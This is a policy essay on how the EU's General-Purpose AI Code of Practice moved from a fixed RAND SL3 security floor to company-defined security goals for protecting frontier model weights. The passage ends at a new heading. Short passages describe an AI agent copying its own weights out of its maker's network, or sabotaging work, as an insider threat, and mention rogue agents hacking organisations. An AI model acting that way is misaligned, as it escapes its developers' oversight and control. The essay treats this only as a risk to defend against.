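# Fixed minimums and self-defined security goals in codes of practice for frontier AI

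## Model theft, security levels and what a voluntary code does

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies that train these models have commercial reasons to protect them from theft. Since August 2025, companies with the most capable general-purpose models have also had a legal duty to protect them under the EU's AI Act, but the Act doesn't specify how strong that protection has to be. Companies may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published on 10 July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's drafters could either set a fixed floor, meaning a minimum level of security that is the same for every company covered, or have each company name the attackers it intends to stop and justify that choice to a regulator. They began with a floor that required protection against well-resourced criminals and the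 company's own staff, and ended with goals that the companies define.

A fixed minimum lets outsiders measure every company against the same standard. A self-defined goal can be tailored to the model it protects, but it also lets a company with poor security set a modest goal and meet it. Which of these matters more depends on what would happen if a model were stolen, and on how well anyone can tell whether a defence works.

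### What a thief gets

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs are good. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, concentrated on the weights because they hold the combined result of everything expensive about a model: computing power, data and improvements in method. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids those expenses. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs to know the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, though the weights may reveal it.

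Theft also removes safeguards. When customers use a model over the internet, the weights stay on the company's servers, and the company can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. None of these controls apply to a stolen copy. Companies also train their models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals out for a small fraction of the original training cost. A stolen copy can't be recalled, either. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked permanently, and it cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. RAND left aside models whose makers publish the weights, because guarding one copy is pointless when anybody can download another.

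The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing someone copying them out of its systems, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it.

### Who might steal it

RAND listed 38 methods of attack, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins, and found real-world examples of the vast majority of them. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND also ranked attackers on a single scale of resources and capabilities, from hobbyists to the best-funded state agencies.

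Criminal groups and company insiders are in the middle of that scale. The experts RAND interviewed worried about insiders more consistently than about most other threats, which makes sense because an employee already has access that an outside hacker would have to gain. States are at the top. RAND judged eight of the 38 methods likely infeasible for anyone below the level of state-backed groups. Several national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company that judges the danger from public incidents will underestimate it.

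A model might also steal its own weights, a threat that RAND's scale of human attackers doesn't cover. If it works as an agent inside its maker's network, writing and running code, it might copy the weights to an outside machine, either because an intruder has manipulated it or because of some aim it acquired in training. In November 2026, BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that rogue agents had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. This is evidence that models can break into computer systems, but weaker evidence about self-copying. Some defences against insiders would also help here, since a narrow, closely watched interface to the weights stops programs as well as people.

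### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each of its five kinds of attacker. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop that kind of attacker, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Multifactor authentication, access logs, internal reviews |
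| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights kept on servers only, central management of encryption keys, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, sign-off by several people, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, hardware protection of weights during use, four independent layers |
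| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for the European dispute because the drafts set SL3 as the minimum. SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds insiders and criminal gangs, which RAND grouped together because they cost about the same to defend against. The defences overlap only in part, so the SL3 list includes both sets.

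RAND defines SL5, the highest level, more cautiously than the lower ones. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, while the lower levels are defined by what a system can likely stop. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

Outsiders can't easily tell where companies stand on this scale. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that no company had stated this publicly. If her guess was about right, an SL3 minimum would have required most developers to strengthen their security somewhat, but not to take exotic measures.

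### Goals and benchmarks

Each level has two parts, and much of the argument over the Code depends on distinguishing them. The security goal is to stop particular kinds of attackers, such as cybercrime syndicates and insiders. The benchmark is the list of concrete measures that experts think a system needs, at a minimum, to achieve that goal, such as allowing access to the weights only through restricted software.

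RAND based its benchmarks on expert judgement drawn from interviews with 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts helped to score how feasible each method of attack was for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), usually assuming that the victim was an average technology company with ordinary protections. RAND first placed each defence in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for the method it countered, so only defences against attacks that required a state went above SL3. It then made several rounds of adjustments, partly to add backups in case a defence failed.

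The result is informed opinion. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the details of SL3, with some wanting the whole list a little stricter and others a little looser. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. They disagreed even on basic matters such as how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

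Two companies can share a security goal and sincerely disagree about what it requires. A fixed list can also fail, because a company can implement every item and still lose its model weights through a route the list does not cover. RAND warned that extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another, and described its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

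The goals are also less exact than they look. A company that promises to stop criminal groups has not specified how many groups or attempts it means. This matters because RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and the chance of at least one success rises with repeated attempts. An attacker with a 1-in-20 chance of success per attempt has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

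A year before the final Code, RAND also addressed the choice between common security levels and self-defined requirements. It observed that general cybersecurity frameworks had been moving away from predefined levels and towards letting each organisation define its own needs. This makes tailoring easier, but it also lets organisations arrive at "wildly different conceptions" of what good security against the same attacker requires. RAND considered this reasonable where an organisation mainly answers for its own economic well-being, but a problem where its security has broad consequences for society. Frontier developers' security has such consequences, at least for models that could help someone do serious harm. RAND also saw a drawback to prescriptive schemes, which can draw a security team's attention away from its organisation's weak points and towards the list of requirements.

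### What the Code adds to the AI Act

Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but no article defines "adequate". The systemic-risk category is for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the protection, where appropriate, to the model's whole life cycle.

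Article 56 provides for codes of practice to add detail to such terms. Under Article 55 (SpringLex, 2024), a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, written for the Act by European standards bodies, replaces it. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed it as an adequate means of showing compliance. The safety and security chapter, one of three, concerns only the small number of companies with systemic-risk models. According to a summary by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, its signatories undertake to protect models and infrastructure against unauthorised release, access and theft.

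Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still provide adequate security and persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in some other way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Code's wording carries more weight than "voluntary" suggests, because it is the closest thing to an official account of what "adequate" means. The drafters also had a reason to be cautious, because a company that finds the terms too burdensome can decline to sign.

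Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters had reported it would (*Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), and must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews, counted 26 signatories at the start of August 2025. The list has since become shorter, but the large companies in that first group are all still on it. Many of the smaller signatories have probably never trained a model large enough for the safety chapter to apply.

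Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is "heading down the wrong path". No major Chinese developer has signed it either.

### Proportionality, and what a floor fixes

The main argument for self-defined goals is proportionality, the principle that a duty should be no heavier than the risk requires. This is a general principle of EU law, and Article 56 applies it to codes of practice by requiring their measures against systemic risk to be proportionate to the severity and probability of those risks.

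A single floor fits the principle of proportionality awkwardly because the 10^25 threshold counts computing operations, and two models above it can differ greatly in the harm a thief could do with them. SL3 might be excessive for the weaker model and too little for the stronger one, whose weights a foreign intelligence service would want. Companies tend to bring up proportionality when they want a lighter duty, but it supports a heavier one just as well when the risk is high. A floor allows for a heavier duty because it sets only the minimum.

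"Floor" is also a loose word, because a rule can hold different things constant:

- **The attacker.** Every company must be able to stop criminal groups and insiders, and each works out how.
- **The controls.** Every company must take the same protective measures, such as encrypting stored weights and having two people approve any access to them.
- **The proof.** Every company must produce the same kind of evidence, for instance a yearly test by an outside team with an insider's access, with the results going to the regulator.

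A rule that specifies only which attacker a company must stop leaves room for new technology, but it can lead to the disagreements RAND found among its experts over what stopping that attacker takes. A rule that lists required controls is easy to inspect against, but the list becomes inadequate once attackers find a way around it. A rule that specifies what proof companies must provide makes their evidence comparable even when their security goals are not. The objection that security rules go out of date applies mainly to lists of controls, because a rule that names an attacker leaves the method open. Naming an attacker does not answer the objection that nobody can check a company's claims, because that objection concerns proof.

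Two other voluntary texts show what companies promise without a common security floor or a statute behind them. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to invest in cybersecurity and insider safeguards for unreleased weights, and to publish frameworks with risk thresholds that each would set for itself. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November 2026, describes those commitments as groundwork. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, the companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the developers promised to disclose capabilities and known risks, admit qualified outside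 evaluators, build ways to shut their systems down and strengthen internal oversight. That summary contains no standard for protecting weights, and Stanciuc noted that there were no shared risk limits, though the signatories agreed to work towards common technical standards. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, the Ottawa law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau objected that such statements never work without regulators to follow up. The objection is weaker against the Code, because a signatory that falls short of it still owes the AI Office adequate security under Article 55.

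## The European drafts that set a fixed floor, and the objections to them

Only the second and third drafts of the Code contained a fixed floor; the first draft and the final text of July 2025 have none. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, whom the AI Office had chosen for their expertise, started work in October 2024 and published the three drafts by the following March. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the discussions, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and the drafters invited written comments on every draft.

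### November 2024: no level

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) left each company to decide how strong its security should be. A signatory would write a framework that matched each tier of risk to the safety and security measures it needed. For unreleased weights, these could include access controls, screening for insider threats, and tests in which security experts try to break in. The draft did not name an attacker or refer to RAND's scale. It did ask companies to report how well their security measures worked and to admit where no adequate measure existed yet.

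This is close to the arrangement in the final Code, so the drafters added the floor partway through and later removed it. Its absence from the first draft may not mean much, though, because the drafters described that draft as light in detail and had not yet chosen a security standard. In a box of open questions, they asked which cybersecurity standards should apply at each tier of risk and how those should differ from the standards in other fields.

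### December 2024: SL3 as a benchmark

The drafters received 354 responses, and some respondents wanted the required measures to be more concrete. On 19 December they published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Under Commitment 12, signatories would protect unreleased weights, and related assets such as unpublished algorithmic insights, from well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The drafters encouraged companies to go to SL4 or above if they expected states to try to steal their models, but did not require it.

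The drafters then set out long lists of controls, introducing each with the words "This will include, but is not limited to", which made the items compulsory. Companies would have to encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. They would have to store the weights on devices that otherwise held only data at least as sensitive, limit the number of people with direct access, and run background checks on anyone who might reasonably obtain such access. Accredited outsiders would review the companies' security frequently.

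They also tied the lists to general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which describes how to run an information security programme, and NIST 800-53, an American government catalogue of controls. Two provisional numerical targets called for the specified controls on 100 per cent of access points to unreleased weights, and the full set of protections on 100 per cent of copies and versions of the weights. The target for copies and versions is repeated under a measure on public disclosure, where it makes no sense. The drafters had warned that they were short of time.

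A RAND benchmark is a list of measures, so by using one, the second draft fixed the controls as well as the attacker to defend against. The draft also included its own list of controls, which differed slightly from RAND's. For example, it called for hardware protection for weights in use "once available and practical", and RAND lists that kind of protection at SL4.

The drafters wrote that they had specified a level they believed to be appropriate, in response to the requests for more concrete measures, and that they expected feedback on it. They did not argue for SL3 over SL2 or SL4. In the same draft, they took nearly the opposite approach to safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. They declined to require a fixed set of these measures because it might become outdated or even counterproductive, and because the field had few solutions known to work. They may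 have thought lists were less risky in security, which has many established standards, but they did not say so.

### March 2025: SL3 as a goal

The second draft drew 336 responses. On 11 March 2025 the same group published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which rewrote the commitment so that companies would "meet at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The drafters said they made the change in response to feedback that the security measures were too prescriptive. They now wanted an "outcome-based approach" that focused on SL3's goal and let companies choose their tools.

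The controls mostly remained as "illustrative examples", though companies still had to follow up-to-date technical standards. The drafters removed the numerical targets from the whole Code. In another part of the draft, they explained that such indicators had been inflexible and easy to game.

A company that stored its weights on machines that also run less sensitive software would have broken a requirement of the second draft, whatever else it did. Under the third draft, it could argue that its other protections would stop the same criminals. A company that implemented every listed control but left open a route that a competent gang could find would have missed the third draft's goal, although under the second draft it could have claimed to have done most of what the lists required.

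The change made the AI Office's job harder, because inspectors can check a list of controls more easily than a goal. Companies would have had to include any available outside security reviews in the Model Report they send to the AI Office about each model. But outside reviews had become an example of good practice, to be carried out "as necessary", so a company that hadn't commissioned one would have had nothing to include. The words "or equivalent" added more uncertainty, because the draft included no test of equivalence.

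The drafters gave companies more freedom over methods but raised the required level of protection in two ways. They added AI systems to the insiders a company must guard against, including a model that copies its own weights out of the company's network or sabotages its work. They also turned SL4 from a suggestion into a duty: companies "shall" research and implement security in line with at least SL4 if they "reasonably foresee" attackers in RAND's fourth category, the leading state-sponsored groups. The second draft relied on whether the company itself expected such attackers, whereas the new wording allows a regulator to dispute what the company should reasonably have foreseen.

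METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* illustrates how a company might have complied. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the third draft, and said it did not represent METR's view of an ideal framework. METR treated SL3 as the minimum and added stricter requirements for models that posed greater risks. The developer would need at least SL4 before developing a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, or do the work of entry-level machine learning researchers at a fraction of the cost.

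METR also noted that security measures at SL4 and above "have not yet been developed". A leading developer could hardly deny that foreign intelligence services might want its weights, but if it admitted this, the new duty would require a level of security that, by METR's account, nobody could yet provide. The duty would therefore have given developers a reason to foresee as few threats as possible.

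SL3 was more attainable, but developers had little time to reach it. The drafters noted that some security measures may take up to a year to implement, and the Act's duties for these models were to apply from August 2025, less than five months after the third draft came out.

### Objections to the controls

The companies' published complaints about security were mostly about the lists of controls. A group of model providers criticized Commitment 12 as "overly prescriptive" and its controls as untested in the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which appears in the German parliament's lobbying register without its endorsers' names. They wanted the drafters to delete the measures on stored weights and on access to weights entirely. They objected, for instance, that the drafters had required dedicated storage devices instead of concentrating on "outcome-based security goals".

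In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft (2025) similarly asked for "risk-based and outcome-oriented" security measures, with technical standards supplying the detail where feasible. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024) shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025. Neither Microsoft nor the joint paper's endorsers mentioned SL3.

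The drafters met many of these objections a month later. Several of their changes correspond closely to complaints in the joint paper:

| Complaint about the second draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing where weights are stored is dangerous | A registry of all devices and locations holding weights | A "secure internal registry", as an example |
| "Non-controlled devices" is unclear | Alerts on copying to "non-controlled devices" | Alerts on copying to "unmanaged devices", as an example |
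| Dedicated storage devices are too prescriptive | A requirement | An example |
| "Once available and practical" creates uncertainty | Hardware protection in use "once available and practical" | The same protection "if feasible", as an example |
| "Algorithmic insights" is unclear | Listed without a definition | Listed as a kind of information "critical to the training of the model" |

The drafters received 336 responses and may well have seen the same points in others, so the match does not prove that this paper caused the changes.

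Most of these objections were reasonable arguments against detailed controls. A rule that requires one kind of chip or one storage arrangement can rule out a better design, and nobody can plan for a duty that begins when a technology becomes "practical". The complaint about storage locations was weaker, because the second draft required companies to keep a registry but not to publish it, and a separate measure limited public disclosure to details that would not undermine security.

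Microsoft appealed to eight standards or families of standards, but the second draft already cited half of them. These standards can help a company manage its security or choose controls, but they don't specify which attackers a frontier developer must be able to stop, so a company could follow them carefully and still aim for SL2.

None of this counts against a floor that names an attacker, and the demand for outcome-based goals supports one, because "criminal syndicates and insiders will probably fail to steal the weights" is an outcome. The third draft met most of the companies' requests on this point while keeping SL3.

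### Objections to one level for everyone

The other half of Microsoft's phrase, "risk-based", is harder to reconcile with a uniform floor. Microsoft wanted the measures to reflect differences in risk between the assets they covered. On a narrow reading, this means an early, half-trained version of a model needs less protection than the finished one. The third draft largely accommodated that by letting companies prioritize the riskier versions. On a broader reading, some models above the AI Act's threshold do not need SL3 at all. Microsoft's paper doesn't make clear which reading the company meant.

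The broader argument depends on how many models the floor would cover. The drafters assumed that only a few models and companies would be in the systemic-risk category, and wrote in the second draft that they might need a more detailed system of tiers if this proved wrong. In their joint paper, model providers pointed to the growing number of models that would cross the 10^25 threshold. They were complaining about paperwork, but the point applies at least as well to security. As computing gets cheaper, models well behind the frontier cross the threshold, and a thief gains little by stealing one if a comparable model is free to download.

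This seems to be the best argument against requiring SL3 of everyone above the threshold. But the drafters could still have set a floor by making SL3 depend on a model's dangerous capabilities, or on its distance from the best openly available model. Their plan to make measures stricter at higher tiers of risk was already a start on such a scheme.

The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, argued that complying with the third draft's safety and security section would take significant money and institutional resources, which would make things harder for European providers. Security has large fixed costs, so the same minimum burdens a small developer more than Google. The drafters had promised to take company size into account and excused small firms from some reporting duties, but they made no exception in the security commitment.

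The drafts were probably right not to lower the floor for small companies. A stolen model is equally dangerous whatever the size of the company that made it. If a small company has trained a model that criminals could use to do serious harm, its size is a reason to give it financial help or more time, but only a weak reason to let it keep the weights less securely.

Microsoft also raised readiness in its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to the German ministry in April 2025. It welcomed several improvements but found some provisions inflexible or "inconsistent with ecosystem readiness for effective implementation". This was a criticism of the draft in general. Applied to SL3, it would be an argument about timing, which a transition period of a year or so could have addressed. It has more force against the SL4 duty, because a transition period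 doesn't help much when nobody knows how to build SL4 security.

### Objections to any floor

Two of the objections would rule out a floor at any level, and neither is very strong.

The joint paper said that existing intellectual property laws protect model weights, and that lawmakers should update those laws if they fall short. But these laws mainly give the owner a claim against a thief. That is little use against an anonymous gang or an employee who has fled abroad, and it does nothing for people harmed by the stolen model. The AI Act deals with the danger to the public, regardless of property law.

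The second objection was that the Code must not contain requirements that exceed the AI Act, since anything more would need new legislation. eco, a German internet industry association with about 1,000 member companies, made this argument in its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It applied the principle to outside testing and copyright, among other things, but did not mention SL3 or the security of weights. The principle is sound, but it doesn't rule out a floor, because defining "adequate" protection is within a code's role under Article 56. It would count against SL3 if that level were clearly more than adequate for some of the models covered, which leads back to the argument about risk.

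The joint paper's endorsers added that Commitment 12 was a poor fit for open-source development. But all three drafts required protection only for unreleased weights, so a company could stop protecting a model once it had decided to publish it. Until then, its weights are as secret as any other company's, and the company may still find out during testing that it shouldn't publish them.

### The case for the floor

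Few people have publicly defended SL3 by name. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, came closest to defending the general idea. His *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* warned that the influence of large American technology companies could turn the Code into a meaningless document that merely legitimised what companies already did. He thought Europe could lose its chance to set a level playing field for safety and competition. Küsters was discussing the draft as a whole, particularly liability and outside evaluation, but letting each company write its own security goal is an obvious way for a code to end up endorsing existing practice.

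Most of the remaining case for a fixed floor comes from the drafters' own principles. They wanted companies to understand clearly how to comply, and they wanted measures that were hard to circumvent. Naming the attacker that companies must defend against serves both aims better than requiring companies to choose a suitable security goal. The drafters also held that proportionality calls for stricter measures where the risk is severe but uncertain. This is important for model weights because a company often learns what a model can do only during or after training, when there are already weights to steal.

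The drafters cited the fact that security measures can take up to a year to put in place as a reason for companies to review their frameworks annually, but it is also a good reason for a floor. Suppose a company plans for modest security because it expects a modest model, and the model turns out to be unusually good at designing pathogens or breaking into networks. The company can delay the release, but it can't protect the weights retroactively, and it may need months to reach SL3. A floor would have required that protection from the start. A company with a self-defined goal can avoid this problem only if it forecasts its models' capabilities well and plans for being wrong.

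This makes a decent case for some floor, but the drafters never explained why it should be SL3, beyond a single sentence about what they believed to be appropriate. One can infer a reason from RAND's scale. SL2 leaves out insiders, and SL4 was out of reach in early 2025, so SL3 was the only level that covered insiders and that companies could plausibly achieve soon.

### Why the drafters removed it

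The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), was published on 10 July and lets each signatory define its own Security Goal. In notes attached to the second and third drafts, the drafters explained why they added SL3 and why they turned it from a benchmark into a goal. They appear to have published no explanation for removing it.

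The documented pressure was on the Code in general. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that several large model providers had said they would not sign the second draft. Kroet (2025), in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, reported that the technology sector was still unhappy the day after the third draft came out. Microsoft kept sending papers to the German government, including two in June 2025, although the register lists them under the AI Act as a whole and they may have dealt with other matters. Member states also had input through the AI Board.

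This suggests that the drafters gave up SL3 to win signatures, but the evidence is incomplete. No large developer is on record as refusing to sign because of SL3. The companies' leverage was also limited because, as Slaughter and May pointed out, the Commission could impose common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

The drafters may also have changed their minds about proportionality, though this and the other explanations are guesses. They had made the security commitment more flexible between the second and third drafts, and they promised further simplification in the last round. Dropping the common level could have looked like the next step, especially if they had come to expect many more models above the threshold. Or they may have doubted whether to base a European legal instrument on the security scale of one American research organisation, which had itself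 warned that its benchmarks were not a compliance regime. The SL4 duty might have caused trouble too, though they could have deleted it and kept SL3.

The drafters probably dropped SL3 between March and July because of an objection to setting a common security level. The published papers contain much less about this than about companies' best-documented complaint, that the security measures were too prescriptive. The drafters had largely dealt with that complaint by March, when they made the controls optional but still specified the attacker that companies had to defend against.

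## The final Code: how a self-defined Security Goal works

Under the final Code, a company names the attackers it intends to stop, puts protections in place against them and describes both to the AI Office. None of the Code's duties mentions a security level, but the glossary still sets a minimum. It defines one kind of attacker in enough detail that a signatory can't leave that attacker out of its goal or assume a much weaker one.

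### The duty and the goal

Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to give their models and the models' physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity throughout the models' life cycle. The word "adequate" comes from the AI Act. Under the Code, the protection must be good enough to keep the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. The company determines what is acceptable under Commitment 4. Its duty to protect a model ends only when it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it must still protect a retired model stored on an old server.

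Measure 6.1 requires the company to define a Security Goal that covers non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors". When setting this goal, the company must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

The Code's glossary specifies how strong these attackers are, though the measure read on its own seems to let the company decide. It defines non-state external threats as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the specific operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place but no existing access to the target. This is narrower than the ordinary English meaning, which would include a teenager with a downloaded hacking tool. The Code also defines "including" to mean that whatever follows it is the minimum. A signatory that names only amateurs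 therefore fails Measure 6.1, whether or not the resulting risk is acceptable.

RAND also describes attackers by their number, time and budget, and the glossary's attacker looks very much like the cybercrime syndicates at SL3. The drafters apparently kept SL3's outside attacker when they removed the reference to SL3.

The definition of insider threats is broad but has no such numbers. It covers hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, and its examples include senior managers, senior researchers, industrial spies inside the company and a model that copies out its own weights. It also covers accidental leaks. But the drafters didn't specify how skilled or well funded an insider might be, or whether they might have accomplices. Two companies could both describe their goal as stopping insiders, even if one planned for an engineer who copies files to a laptop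 and the other for a system administrator whom a competitor has been paying for a year.

The goal covers states only as "other expected threat actors". A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to target its model must include such attackers in its goal, but the final Code no longer specifies SL4, or any other level, for that case. "Expected" might mean attackers that a company should "reasonably foresee", as in the third draft, or only those it actually expects.

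Unlike RAND's levels, the measure sets no standard for success. A Security Goal lists only the attackers that the company's protections are "intended" to stop. How often the protections may fail depends on how much risk is acceptable.

### Controls that a company may replace

Measure 6.2 requires appropriate protections that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix lists 25 objectives in five groups: general network security, stored weights, the software that can access the weights, insiders, and assurance that the protections work. Each objective has at least one control. For example, to prevent unauthorised physical access to the machines that hold the weights, a company restricts entry to the staff who need it and inspects the sites regularly.

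A company may replace a listed control, for instance because the control doesn't suit its infrastructure, but the replacement has to achieve the same objective. For example, a company may keep its encryption keys in a cloud provider's security hardware instead of on a Trusted Platform Module, the dedicated chip that the appendix specifies, but it must then explain to the AI Office how the alternative protects the weights.

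This is stricter than the third draft, in which most of the controls were only illustrative examples. The drafters made the controls harder to avoid in the same revision that removed the common level.

Five of the controls apply only "as appropriate": encryption of the weights, hardware protection for weights in use, outside security reviews, exercises in which testers attack the company's systems, and rewards for people who report flaws. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company can't drop encryption just because it is inconvenient. Outside reviews are further limited because they serve an objective that applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The company is the first judge of its own expertise, so a large developer with a good security team could decide that it needs no outside review.

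Companies may also introduce the protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. This makes sense early in training, when the model can barely write a paragraph, but it is riskier near the end, when capabilities may improve faster than a security team can install the next set of defences.

### What the AI Office receives

Measure 7.3 sets out the security part of the Model Report. The company describes its Security Goal, lists all the protections it has implemented, explains how they meet the goal and justifies any replacement for a listed control. As part of the explanation, it reports how far its protections align with international standards or other guidance. The drafters gave RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example of such guidance. A company can still measure itself against SL3, and the AI Office can ask why it falls short, but falling short isn't in itself a breach.

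Measure 7.3 doesn't require the company to justify its choice of goal. Measure 7.2 comes closest, requiring the company to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, state its safety margins and list the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. A thorough justification would have to address theft of the model, and so would defend the goal indirectly, but a company might discuss only what customers can do with the model.

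The Code is less strict about outside scrutiny of security than about outside scrutiny of capabilities. A company that tests a model for dangerous capabilities without an independent evaluator must explain why. A company must include any outside security review it has, as far as confidentiality allows, but it doesn't have to explain why if it has none.

The AI Office may also receive some of this information late. It normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it may accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim version must include the argument that the risks are acceptable, but it can leave out the Security Goal. The Office should already know something about the company's plans by then, because the Framework has to outline the protections needed at each tier of risk.

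A company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think its justification no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also do so at least every six months, with some exceptions. Small companies may write shorter reports, but the same minimum goal applies to them. A company must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary leaves out details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets. No measure expressly requires it to include the Security Goal. The AI Office is therefore the main check on a weak goal, and it has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

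### The exemption for models behind the best open one

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption addresses the objection that a uniform minimum would cover models hardly worth stealing. A provider doesn't have to set a Security Goal for an exempt model or apply any of the controls in Appendix 4 to it, though Article 55 of the Act has no such exception.

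For this comparison, the glossary defines "model" as a single version of a model, so a company can't combine one open model's programming skill with another's knowledge of chemistry and argue that together they outperform its own model. On a literal reading, the open model must also be in the systemic-risk category, because the chapter uses "model" only for models in that category.

The drafters didn't explain how to measure "inferior". Elsewhere in the Code, a company can get lighter treatment for a model that is no riskier than an older one, but only if the new model scores no higher than the older one on any of the relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin. Commitment 6 has no comparable test. A model could be worse than an open rival at most tasks but better at virology, which may be the capability a thief wants. The text doesn't settle whether such a model counts as inferior, but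 signatories accept that they should interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so the sensible reading is that the open model has to be better at everything dangerous.

The boundary moves whenever somebody releases a better downloadable model. If the best downloadable model scores 80 on a single scale of capability, Commitment 6 requires a company to protect its model that scores 85 but not its model that scores 75. If another developer then releases a downloadable model that scores 90, both of the company's models are exempt, with no waiting period. The length of the duty therefore depends on how far downloadable models lag. If they took six months to overtake a new flagship, the Code would require the company to guard its weights for about six months, however much it had spent on training. The company would probably keep guarding them for commercial reasons, but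 perhaps less carefully.

One reckless release of an open model can thus lower the security requirements for every signatory whose model is less capable. But criminals can already use the open model, so securing the weaker ones does little to keep dangerous capabilities from them, provided that the open model is better in every way that matters.

The exemption creates a harder problem during training. A partly trained model is less capable than the best open model, and each version counts separately, so on a literal reading it is exempt until it matches that model. The company then immediately needs defences that, by the drafters' earlier estimate, may take up to a year to put in place, so a prudent company would prepare earlier even if not required to. Measure 6.1 refers to expected capabilities, but that reference cannot apply to a company with only exempt models, because such a company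 has no Security Goal.

### What changed after the second draft
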